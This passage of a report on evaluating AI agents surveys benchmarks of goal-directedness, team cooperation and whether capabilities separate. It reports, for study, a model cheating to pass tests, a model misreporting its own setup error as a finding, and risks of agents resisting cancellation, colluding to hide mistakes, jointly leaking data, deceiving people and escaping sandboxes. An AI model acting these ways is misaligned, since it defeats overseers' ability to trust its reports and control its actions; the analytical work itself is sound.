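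Part of that gap may arise because METR times professionals who are seeing each task for the first time, and whom it compares to new employees or freelancers. A company's own engineers may need 15 minutes for something that would take a newcomer two hours, so the same task would count as much shorter if they were timed instead. Naam's comparison also uses extrapolations from other benchmarks rather than horizons that METR measured. Even so, familiarity alone probably can't explain a factor of 33, and an assessor would be unwise to assume that an agent with a week-long horizon can do a week of any job.

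### Having an ability and using it

An agent can score low on a long task because it lacks the ability to do it or because it has the ability but doesn't use it. Researchers have tried to separate the two by measuring *goal-directedness*, which here means how strongly a goal shapes what an agent does.

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It starts from a candidate goal and a set of imaginary agents that pursue the goal with varying reliability but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) The score shows how much better the most accurate of these imaginary agents predicts the real agent's choices than a blind guess would. For a single choice among n actions, it is:

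goal-directedness = max over π of the average of [log₂ π(a) − log₂(1/n)]

- a is the action that the real agent takes.
- π(a) is the probability that an imaginary agent would take the same action.
- 1/n is the probability that a blind guess gives it.
- "max" means using whichever imaginary agent predicts best.

Suppose the backup agent repeatedly has to choose between an old database and a current one, and the candidate goal is to copy the current one. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the imaginary agent that best predicts its choices also chooses correctly 90% of the time, and the score is about 0.53 bits. An agent that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores zero because the goal doesn't help to predict its choices.

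Assessors can use the measure without access to the agent's internal workings, and they can try several candidate goals to see which fits best. But the measure can't distinguish an agent that lacks an ability from one that doesn't use it. An agent scores zero if it tries hard but can't tell the databases apart, and also if it can tell them apart but doesn't try.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured models' abilities separately from their goal-directedness, which they define as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They gave models tasks that required gathering information, mental effort or carrying out a plan, and used smaller subtasks to estimate how good each model was at the relevant skills. They could then compare each model's performance on a full task with the performance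 they would expect if it used those skills fully.

Suppose a backup will finish in time only on the faster of two disks. Testing an agent on subtasks might show that it can time a disk accurately by taking ten readings and can pick the faster disk once it has the times. If these abilities should let it choose correctly 95% of the time, but it manages only 70% because it takes a single reading, the 25-point gap comes from not using an ability it has.

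Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested fell short in this way on at least some tasks, particularly when they had to gather information. Prompts designed to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Those models are now old, so the finding may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, but the method still applies. One weakness of the method is that combining skills may be a separate skill, so a model that can do every part but can't keep track of them together would appear not to be using its abilities fully.

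*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by examining the model's internal activity. It uses probes, simple programs trained to read information from that activity, to recover where an agent believes things are and which actions it plans to take. If the agent walks into a wall, the probes may show that it believed there was a door there. In that case, its actions made sense given its beliefs, and the error was in its understanding. The method is limited because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it acts.

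Whether an agent lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it matters for risk, because an unused ability may be easy to bring out. If an agent fails because it takes one reading instead of ten, a user might fix the problem by adding a sentence to its instructions or a checking step to its scaffold. An agent that can't interpret the readings would need more help.

### Marking models as if they were employees

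Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as designing a graphic, analysing data and planning a research project. They marked each result by hand against a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the job over to the model.

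In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported the November results for six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model can average 82% and still complete no jobs acceptably, for much the same reason that a 99% success rate per step can produce mostly failures. If a job had ten rubric items and a model met each one independently with a probability of 0.82, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time, and with a probability of 0.65, about 1% of the time. The items a model misses are also likely to be the harder ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn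 them into experiments that someone could run.

An agent that checks its own work can mistake its own error for a result, as GPT-6 Astra did in the October round. It had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its conclusion would have been wrong even if it had carried out every later step perfectly.

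In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Models that rely on a first attempt might have ability they aren't using, and a scaffold that required three drafts might help. But more drafts won't help much if a model can't tell which of its drafts is best, or prefers its own draft to a better human one.

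Epoch's sample is small and reflects one organization's taste, and other tests suggest that the gap is closing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The Remote Labor Index is a broader test of whether a paying client would accept an agent's work on a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

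According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found a similar weakness in judgement when it asked models to design new tests for AI systems. Its staff considered none of the tests useful. The article suggests this is because developers can train models by trial and error on coding and maths, where a program can check the answers, but few programs can check whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

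The risk from an autonomous agent depends on how easily it can tell whether it has succeeded. An agent trying to break into a server finds out immediately whether each attempt worked, and can keep trying until one does. An agent trying to manipulate an organization over several months gets slower and more ambiguous feedback, so its mistakes are harder to correct. Scores on office work could therefore understate how well the same model would perform in a cyberattack.

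### Whether the goal has to be the agent's own

Akinrele and colleagues consider current systems' dependence on outside goals a gap. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* allows an agent's goals to come from a user or from the agent itself, provided that the agent pursues them by planning and carrying out several steps. This broader view suits goal pursuit as a skill, because an agent can have that skill whether or not the goal is its own.

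Even when someone else sets the goal, the agent has to keep track of it over hundreds of steps. Akinrele and colleagues list goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original aim, among the recurring problems. The agent also has to set subgoals that nobody gave it. To make the company's backup, for example, it has to treat free disk space as a goal, in some sense, although the company never asked for it.

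An agent should drop a subgoal of this kind once the reason for it is gone. If the company cancels the backup, a well-behaved agent stops clearing the disk. An agent that continues, or resists the cancellation, may have come to treat free space as something closer to a goal in itself. Cancelling tasks partway through would therefore be a useful test, though an agent might also continue because it failed to register the message.

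GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows how hard it can be to tell which goal an agent is pursuing. METR wanted it to solve the tasks, but the goal of passing the tests explains some of its actions better. The model may have misread the request, or its training may have taught it to seek high marks regardless of the request. MacDermott and colleagues' measure could compare the two goals by how well each predicts the model's behaviour. However, both goals predict the same actions on a task that offers no way to cheat, so an assessor could tell them apart only on tasks where cheating is possible.

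## Coordinating actions with other agents and with people

The backup agent has worked almost alone so far, but goal pursuit can also depend on "cooperative actions" in the second sense, meaning the contributions of several agents or people.

### What other agents add

Other agents can save time. Suppose clearing the disk and writing the script take an hour each and can be done at the same time, while the remaining steps take four hours in total and must be done in order. One agent needs six hours and two agents need five. A third agent saves no more time because no other step can run in parallel.

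Dividing the work also leaves each agent with less to keep track of. Other agents and people may have access that the first agent lacks, such as an administrator's right to install software.

Agents can also check one another's work. A second agent could restore the new backup and compare it with the live records. But two copies of one model may make the same mistake, and if both treat the old database as live, the second will approve the first one's error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a team can carry one model's error through several roles and make it hard to tell which member made an important choice. It considers teams most defensible when their members really differ, for example in permissions, models or expertise.

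### Cooperation as a level of autonomy

One published scale makes cooperation a level of autonomy. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, each level adds a property and brings new risks:

| Level | Name | What is new | Examples of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic | The same input always gives the same output, by steps a supervisor can follow | – |
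| 2 | Non-transparent | The supervisor can't follow the steps | Misuse |
| 3 | Indeterministic | The same input can give different outputs | – |
| 4 | Adaptable | The system learns while in use | Tampering with its reward, or meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose |
| 5 | Cooperative | It changes its interactions with its surroundings with the aid of other agents | Deceiving people or persuading them to allow unauthorized actions |
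| 6 | Autopoietic (self-producing) | It modifies its own structure, or copies itself without human aid | Escaping from a restricted test environment and replicating |

The example for level 5 is a system that adds or removes input channels with help from humans or other AI systems. The backup agent would reach this level if it could get an administrator to connect it to the new server's activity log. Getting this kind of help is closer to adaptation than to teamwork, which explains why persuasion is among the risks.

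The scale comes from *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, which Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) wrote for managers and lawyers without technical training. The last of its five levels is an "open system", which can expand its original input by cooperating with other systems or finding its own data. Gipiškis and colleagues say they split openness into cooperation and self-modification. But the original definition concerns where a system gets its input, so self-modification looks like a new property.

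The 2024 version also describes levels 3 to 6 as transparent, whereas the original describes every level from 2 upwards as non-transparent. The change is probably a mistake. Read literally, the 2024 version has no place for a language-model agent that produces varying outputs through steps nobody can trace, however well the agent learns or cooperates.

A single ladder also forces the properties into one order. Five yes-or-no properties allow 32 combinations, but the ladder covers only six. For example, it leaves out coordination without learning, though two simple scheduling programs could coordinate by fixed rules. An assessor would lose less information by recording each property separately.

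Simmler and Frischknecht use a separate scale for the division of work between person and machine. At the lowest level, the machine only suggests options. At each higher level in turn, it acts with approval, acts unless someone vetoes the action, acts and reports afterwards, and finally acts without telling anyone.

### What it takes to cooperate

In 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues divided the ability to cooperate into four components. *Understanding* means predicting what others will do, given what they believe and want. *Communication* means sharing information that others can use and trust. *Commitment* means making promises that others can rely on. *Institutions* are shared rules and arrangements that support the other three, such as a rule that only one agent at a time may write to a disk. Institutions belong to a group, so no test of a single agent can fully measure them.

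An experiment with pairs of programming agents found failures that resemble gaps in understanding, communication and commitment. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. They had checked that the features were compatible, but most tasks required changes to overlapping code.

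When pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had to add one feature each, they succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong, and they left some direct questions unanswered. They also broke explicit promises, misjudged their partners' plans, and overwrote code believing that the changes would merge cleanly. Messaging reduced clashes between the two sets of changes but didn't raise the success rate, so avoiding each other's lines of code wasn't enough. Khatua and colleagues suspect that agents need the same skills to work with people, but these tasks involved only agents.

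Better organization can remove much of this loss. *Relic* (2026) compares three setups on 47 of these pairs of features, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every role. One agent working alone completed 26 pairs, two agents under the benchmark's standard arrangement completed 13, and two agents under Relic's own system completed 28. The lead of 28 over 26 is too small to mean much, and Relic's developers ran the comparison themselves. But two agents improved from 13 to 28 with the same model, so a low team score may be due more to how the agents are organized than to their abilities.

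Agents can also follow a team's procedures without getting the job done. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) scores the two separately for teams of programming agents. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the team workflow in 78.4% of scenarios but resolved the software issue in only 35.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the workflow about equally often (47.2% and 53.2%), but Opus 5.5 resolved 20.8% of issues and DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 13.6%.

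### When a team does better than one agent

Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than the single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

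| Task | Change relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, a coordinator could send agents to search different sources at once, while a single agent searched them one at a time. In Minecraft, one agent needed three short steps to make an item: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. This left less of the team's budget for the task.

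Extra agents also tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A model in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows why discussion can harm a team that starts out strong:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

- p is the share of agents that have the right answer before a round of discussion.
- a is the chance that the discussion corrects an agent that is wrong.
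- b is the chance that it misleads an agent that is right.

Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. If 60% of the agents start out right, one round raises the figure to 66%. If 90% start out right, one round lowers it to 84%, because there are few agents to correct and many to mislead. Over many rounds, both figures approach a / (a + b), or 75%. If a reliable outside check, such as a program that tests code, blocks every change from right to wrong, b falls to zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%. The model is crude because it assumes an agent is no more likely to change its mind when every other agent disagrees with it than when only one does.

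Kim and colleagues also found that checking matters. They report that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra computational work that coordination failures caused, but the share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Many reported gains from teamwork come from extra computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers, such as by voting. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The nine studies aren't a random sample, since six were sceptical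 audits. But *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) also found by experiment that, with equal amounts of reasoning, one agent matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts.

In many of these tests every agent saw the same question, so discussion could add no information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which discussion can help: the agents hold different pieces of the evidence, an outside check can distinguish good changes from bad ones, or different models make different mistakes. None of these guarantees success. In a test that split the evidence among five agents, a small, old model answered correctly 18% of the time when the agents debated, but 93% of the time when one agent saw all the evidence.

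Large teams can still gain from communication. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 agents, all running the same small model, into teams of various sizes. Medium-sized teams did better than either 100 separate agents or one team of 100. As the total grew from 10 agents to 20, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score of communicating teams and 0.64% to that of separate agents. At equal cost, teams of ten overtook agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, although the small model's cost was based on computing time and GPT-5.6 Sol's on list prices.

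The gain is useful only if someone can tell which result is best. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), running three agents in parallel on machine-learning problems improved the best result they produced, but the result the system chose to submit was about as good as before. Like single agents, teams should therefore be most dangerous on tasks where success is easy to recognize.

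### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematical proof is such a task, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed up without limit in a finite time. This settled a question that had been open for about 90 years.

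OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. They asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's best insights with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in formal language and check it.

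The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on this problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they probably did most of their work separately. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce as much. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". In a blog post, Willison (2026) estimated $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, but that figure covers all the problems the agents attempted.

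The result shows that a very large team can work productively on one problem, but not how much the teamwork contributed. OpenAI reports no comparison with agents working separately and doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work. The model was also new, and OpenAI replaced it with a better version during the run. People made several of the important decisions, including which problem to concentrate on. They may also have had a useful hint, since they began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two problems of this kind. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used OpenAI's tools in their work on related problems. Credit is in dispute, and OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release.

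Other jobs are harder to divide among agents. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a programmer who ran 16 agents in parallel found that they stopped being useful when they collided on the same bug. Ten thousand agents can try different routes to a proof, but they would get in one another's way if they all tried to repair the same backup script.

### What ratings of single agents miss

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among agents by what the agents want and what people want from them:

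- *Miscoordination*: agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, as the programming pairs did.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two departments' agents might each delete the other's files to make room for their own backups.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people don't want them to. Agents that set prices for rival shops might keep them high together.

They point out that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, although a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but has no internet connection, and another has a connection but can't open the records. Neither could leak the records alone, so each would pass a test for leaking data. If both can use a shared folder, they can leak the records together.

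Testing agents in pairs wouldn't always be enough either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example with three random bits, each 0 or 1, and an answer that is 1 if the number of ones is odd. An agent that knows one bit can only guess the answer, and so can two agents that pool their bits, but three agents can work it out. A company might similarly split a password among three employees so that no two could use it, but the protection would fail if all three employees' agents shared what they knew.

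A group can also cause harm that none of its members would cause alone. Gipiškis and colleagues cite the brief stock market crash of 2010, caused partly by interactions among trading programs that each worked as intended. For the programming pairs, by contrast, individual scores would have overstated what they could do together. Assessors therefore have to test the group that a company plans to deploy, with the same permissions and channels between agents.

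Even an accurate rating of cooperative skill doesn't show whose interests the skill serves. Agents that communicate clearly and keep their promises can use those skills to run a backup or to fix prices. Agents that can make believable promises can also make believable threats, and Hammond and colleagues list threats and extortion among the risks of commitment. A company that assigns one agent to review another's work needs them to exchange information accurately, but it doesn't want them to agree to hide a mistake. A reviewer that cooperates very well with the agent it checks could be worse than no reviewer, because the company would trust its approval.

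## Whether the three parts can be separated

A capability profile is useful only if its ratings can differ. If every system that understood its surroundings also pursued goals well, one rating could replace two. "Separate" can mean several things here:

- *Logical separability*: nothing rules out a system that has one part and lacks another.
- *Statistical separability*: among the systems that exist, a score on one part is a poor guide to the score on another.
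- *Engineering separability*: a developer can add, remove or improve one part and leave the others much as they were.

Parts can be statistically linked and still be changed separately. Fast cars usually have good brakes, but a mechanic can fit a bigger engine and leave the brakes alone.

### A proof that broad goal pursuit needs understanding

The main argument against logical separability is a theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its environment responds to its actions.

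Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state in full. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent's goal is to bring about a certain state now, on the next step or eventually. Goals can follow one another in a sequence, whose length is called its *depth*, and they can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can.

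The theorem also requires that, on every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

Anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out the environment's probabilities, with an error of at most:

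error = √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. With a far worse agent, whose δ is 0.9, P can still be recovered to within about 0.07 at a depth of about 900. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs an accurate model for long sequences.

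The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a copying command succeeds 70% of the time. A tester asks the agent to run it ten times and to choose, with its first action, whether it wins if the command succeeds at most r times or if it succeeds more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of winning, but when r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A good agent therefore switches at 7, and the tester learns that the command succeeds about seven times in ten. An agent that only had to do half as well as possible might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives a rougher estimate. More attempts make the estimate more precise, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

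Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

### Mistakes, randomness and hidden information

No real agent performs well on every goal, and the agent repairing the nightly backup can't see the whole network. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, November 2026) describes results with weaker conditions, which allow the agent to act partly at random, see only part of its environment and do badly on some goals, provided that its average shortfall across a chosen set of test tasks is small. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains the proofs.

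The argument again represents predictions as bets. Suppose the backup agent sees the same command prompt in two different runs and must bet on whether its next copy will contain today's orders. In one run it has seen that the database stopped growing a month ago, so "no" is right 90% of the time. In the other it has found the new server, so "yes" is right 90% of the time. If the agent has forgotten which run it is in, it has to bet the same way in both, and it wins half its bets on average instead of 90%. An agent that does much better must have kept some record of what it saw. A competent agent therefore needs memory as well as prediction whenever what it currently sees leaves out something important.

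A single bet shows only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, so a 60% chance and a 95% chance look the same. Nayebi proves that a tester can recover the probability by asking the agent to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery, and varying the lottery's odds.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of their surroundings. For agents that act deterministically and see everything, Cifuentes shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. But Cifuentes points out that the result for agents that see only part of their surroundings holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so the agent can do as well as possible by choosing the likelier alternative and then wandering at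 random. It may reach a goal without knowing that it has. The result might not hold if slowness were penalized, as it is in most real tasks.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a system that pursues a wide range of long-term goals well but has a poor model of its environment. It doesn't rule out the reverse, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a good model and still fail because it plans badly. They also say the theorem establishes only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A good model does make goal pursuit easier to achieve, because a suitable planning procedure could use it to find good actions for any well-defined objective. But a person or a training process still has to supply that procedure.

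The theorem also does not apply to narrow agents. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the next step can perform perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Nayebi gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm by comparing the temperature with a set point. Similarly, a fixed script might repair one common backup fault very reliably without a model of the network.

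It is uncertain how far today's systems meet the condition of breadth. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed three studies of agency and found weak positive evidence, confined to narrow domains. Those studies date from 2025, and leading models have since broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without help. This narrows the gap the review describes between programming and dangerous tasks, but hacking is still a technical domain.

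Even a broadly competent agent may not understand rare events. At a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points, so if an action has a 1% chance of wiping a disk, the agent could meet the condition while treating that accident as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which excludes permanent deletion. It therefore offers little assurance about the most damaging misunderstandings.

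Adaptation hardly appears in the theorem because the set of actions is fixed. One could include it by listing "install software" as an action that does nothing until an administrator grants permission. Having permission would then be one more state for the agent to reach, and adaptation would become a form of goal pursuit, as it is in Sifakis's later design. But whoever wrote the list would have to anticipate every action the agent might gain, which assessors often can't do.

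### Whether high capability entails agency

A related dispute is whether a very capable system must pursue goals. In one online exchange, a participant argued that superhuman intelligence necessarily includes agency. The participant started from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and reasoned that some environments are too complex for any single action to succeed, so a highly intelligent system must be able to plan.

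The other participant used "capability" to mean how well a system performs tasks. A system that generates text or images can be very good at many tasks without planning or acting to achieve anything, so on this definition a system can be capable without being an agent.

Much of the disagreement is about how to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure scores agents by the rewards they collect, so a high score requires skill at collecting them by definition. The argument against separating the parts also applies only to the ability to plan, which a system could have without ever planning for a purpose of its own. The world-model theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it derives knowledge from an agent's competence, whereas the argument needs to derive agency from knowledge or skill.

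The defender of capable systems without agency later conceded that developers were less likely to build such systems, especially before building agents. That seems a better argument than the one from definitions. Customers pay for finished work as well as answers, which gives companies a reason to turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. This might take only a short program, as the Scientist AI example showed.

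### Capability, generality and control in a small world

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, began from the opposite suspicion, that talk of a single "level" of intelligence mixes up properties with different effects on risk. They proposed measuring three of them. The first two come from an *agent characteristic curve*, which plots an agent's success rate against the difficulty of its tasks:

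- *Capability* is the area under the curve.
- *Generality* is how steeply the curve falls.
- *Control* is how predictable the agent's path is. Its formula is the greatest possible entropy of the states visited, minus the entropy of the states that the agent is expected to visit.

Suppose one agent solves every task up to a difficulty of 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. If each agent's success rate is plotted against difficulty, the area under both curves is 5, so the agents are equally capable. The first is more general because it has no gaps among the easier tasks. This is an unusual use of "general", which here means reliability up to some level of difficulty rather than the variety of subjects an agent can handle.

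Burden and Hernández-Orallo use the example of a grid in which an agent has a limited number of steps to reach a goal square and may fall into pits that it can't leave. A grid's difficulty is the chance that a random walker would fail in it. An agent that finds the goal only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that finds it only in the upper half of the grid is specialized. They say that an agent in this example can have high capability and low control, or the reverse, although the two properties often go together.

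The paper concludes that the factors are largely independent but still affect one another. For instance, more control over an environment can give an agent new affordances, which make it more capable. A more capable agent may find weaknesses that give it more control.

This is a position paper, so these conclusions come from reasoning about the definitions, not from experiments. Burden and Hernández-Orallo's argument that more control makes an agent safer also has a gap. They reason that an agent that heads straight for the goal is less likely to stray into a pit, but they measure control only on the grids where the agent usually succeeds, and risk on all of them. An agent could therefore score high on control by walking straight to the goal in easy grids, and still be risky because it walks into pits in hard ones.

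The curves don't show how often real systems differ in these properties, which is a question for statistics.

### How much one factor explains

To study whether the three parts can be separated, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for a few underlying factors that account for the differences. If a single factor explained all the variance, one number per model would be enough to reproduce every score.

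*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a dominant factor, as did an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, whose result Krakauer reports. The table shows how much of the variance the dominant factor explained in the last three analyses.

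| Analysis | Data | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% after allowing for release dates |

For comparison, one factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores on mental tests. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that models differ mainly in overall ability.

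Part of the pattern comes from mixing old models with new ones. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, and the same thing happens with models released years apart. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77% once he removed the trend over time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that wide date ranges and sparse data push such figures up. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor appeared to stand in for model size and disappeared in an analysis that treated size separately.

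The common factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialize in reasoning. The later group contains only four models, so this is at most weak evidence of a decline. Krakauer also reports that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative after he removes the common factor, with an average of −0.24. This is poor evidence of trade-offs between abilities, because removing a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces the average to about −0.25.

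Epoch AI's analysis is more relevant to goal pursuit. Its second factor is of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they do well at agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the second factor as weak evidence for the contingent world, where the parts could diverge as soon as a developer changed its priorities.

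A more elaborate analysis, posted online in the summer of 2026, separated agentic capabilities from fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and older question-answering tests. But only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs produced different factors until the analysts added assumptions about how models and people should rank. The data are too sparse to establish how many factors there are.

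None of these studies was designed to measure understanding, adaptation and goal pursuit, so a strong common factor can't show that the three always vary together. The factor may exist because most benchmarks require similar things of a model. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens with a complete record of its earlier moves. People given that record scored about 98%, but several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the test shows that having information and using it can be different abilities, a difference that ordinary scores can miss.

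### Whether knowledge predicts performance as an agent

Comparing ordinary benchmarks with tests of agents bears more directly on whether the parts can be separated. *A Proxy for Agentic Capability Evaluation* (2026) argues that cheaper tests should in principle predict how well a model performs as an agent. Fixing a software bug, for example, takes planning, writing code and checking it, and such tests already measure all three.

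In practice the prediction is only moderately good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 20 models' scores on two tests of knowledge with their success on τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. The rank correlation was 0.60. If the relationship is roughly linear, the share of the original uncertainty that remains after learning the first score is:

remaining uncertainty = √(1 − r²)

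With a correlation r of 0.60, 80% of the uncertainty remains. Even a correlation of 0.90 would leave 44%.

*APTBench* (2025) gives one reason why general test scores only weakly predict performance on agent tasks. Most of the models it examined scored between 80 and 90 on general tests of knowledge and maths, but between 15 and just over 40 on command-line tasks. General scores this close together can't do much to rank the models on other tests. A few models did well on every kind of agent test, which suggests that agent skill may have a common factor of its own.

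*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the parts differ. It uses ordinary benchmarks to predict how well each of 15 model services would carry out the individual operations in τ²-Bench, then compares the predictions with the actual results. Models with similar benchmark profiles could differ substantially in execution. The gaps were consistent across subsets of tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the measurements of individual operations also made predictions of the final task scores much more accurate.

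### The kind of separability an assessor needs

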